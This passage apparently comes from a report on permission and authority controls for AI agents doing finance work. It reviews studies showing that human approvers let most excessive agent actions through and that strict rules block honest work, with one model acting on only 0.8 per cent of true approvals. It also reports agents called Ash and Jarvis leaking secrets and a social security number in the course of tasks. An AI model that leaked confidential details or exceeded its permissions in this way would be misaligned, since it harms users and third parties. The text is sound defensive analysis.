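Checking authority in software adds almost no delay. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker took about 2.6 microseconds per decision, and Ghosh's checks took about a millisecond. Human approval takes longer, and the firm may wait hours for a second signer while a real crew goes unpaid.

Strict rules also block honest work. The protocol accepted 69 of Ghosh's 83 honest messages, marked 12 as unproven and rejected two. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 acted on only 0.8 per cent of true approvals under a two-of-three rule. Such a system is secure mainly because it rarely acts, and staff would soon look for a way around it.

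Human approval is less reliable than it looks in the diagrams. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another left the review to a model, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence.

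The third group saw fewer prompts than the group that reviewed every action, 10.9 on average compared with 18, but its rate of blocking excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The figures imply that even the people who reviewed every action let through roughly four in ten of the excessive ones.

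Other studies suggest why. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do.

This weakens the authority cut, which assumes that honest signers don't approve false claims. If two signers each independently approve 40 per cent of bad requests, both will approve 16 per cent of them. If the second approves every request the first has approved, both will approve 40 per cent.

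Asking for approval less often should help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that prompts in its coding tool fell by 84 per cent when the tool could act freely inside a closed-off environment. The remaining prompts need to show the consequences of an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. "Update supplier record" looks routine, but the director would be more likely to stop if she also saw the old and new account numbers, the £20,000 due to leave at three o'clock, and a note that nobody had phoned the supplier.

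### Harm in what the agent says

A gate on the payment tool does not restrict what the accounts agent writes in its replies. While the agent waits for a valid approval, it might quote the supplier's current account number to the person asking, or mention that the director is away until Monday. A fraudster could use either detail in the next attempt.

Ash did something similar in another case that Shapira and colleagues describe. It said in a public Discord channel that it would reply "silently via email only" about a secret, so everyone there learned that the secret existed. Jarvis had permission to read the email containing the social security number, and it was able to write to the person it sent the number to. A gate that checked only whether Jarvis could use email would have allowed it to read the first email and send the second.

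A filter on outgoing messages can catch an account number, but it will probably miss a remark about the director's holiday. Controlling what the model reads is safer. If the harness loads only information that everyone in the channel may see, the model can't reveal anything else to them, however persuasive they are. The agent would then be less useful to the real finance director, who would have to ask about bank details in a private channel.
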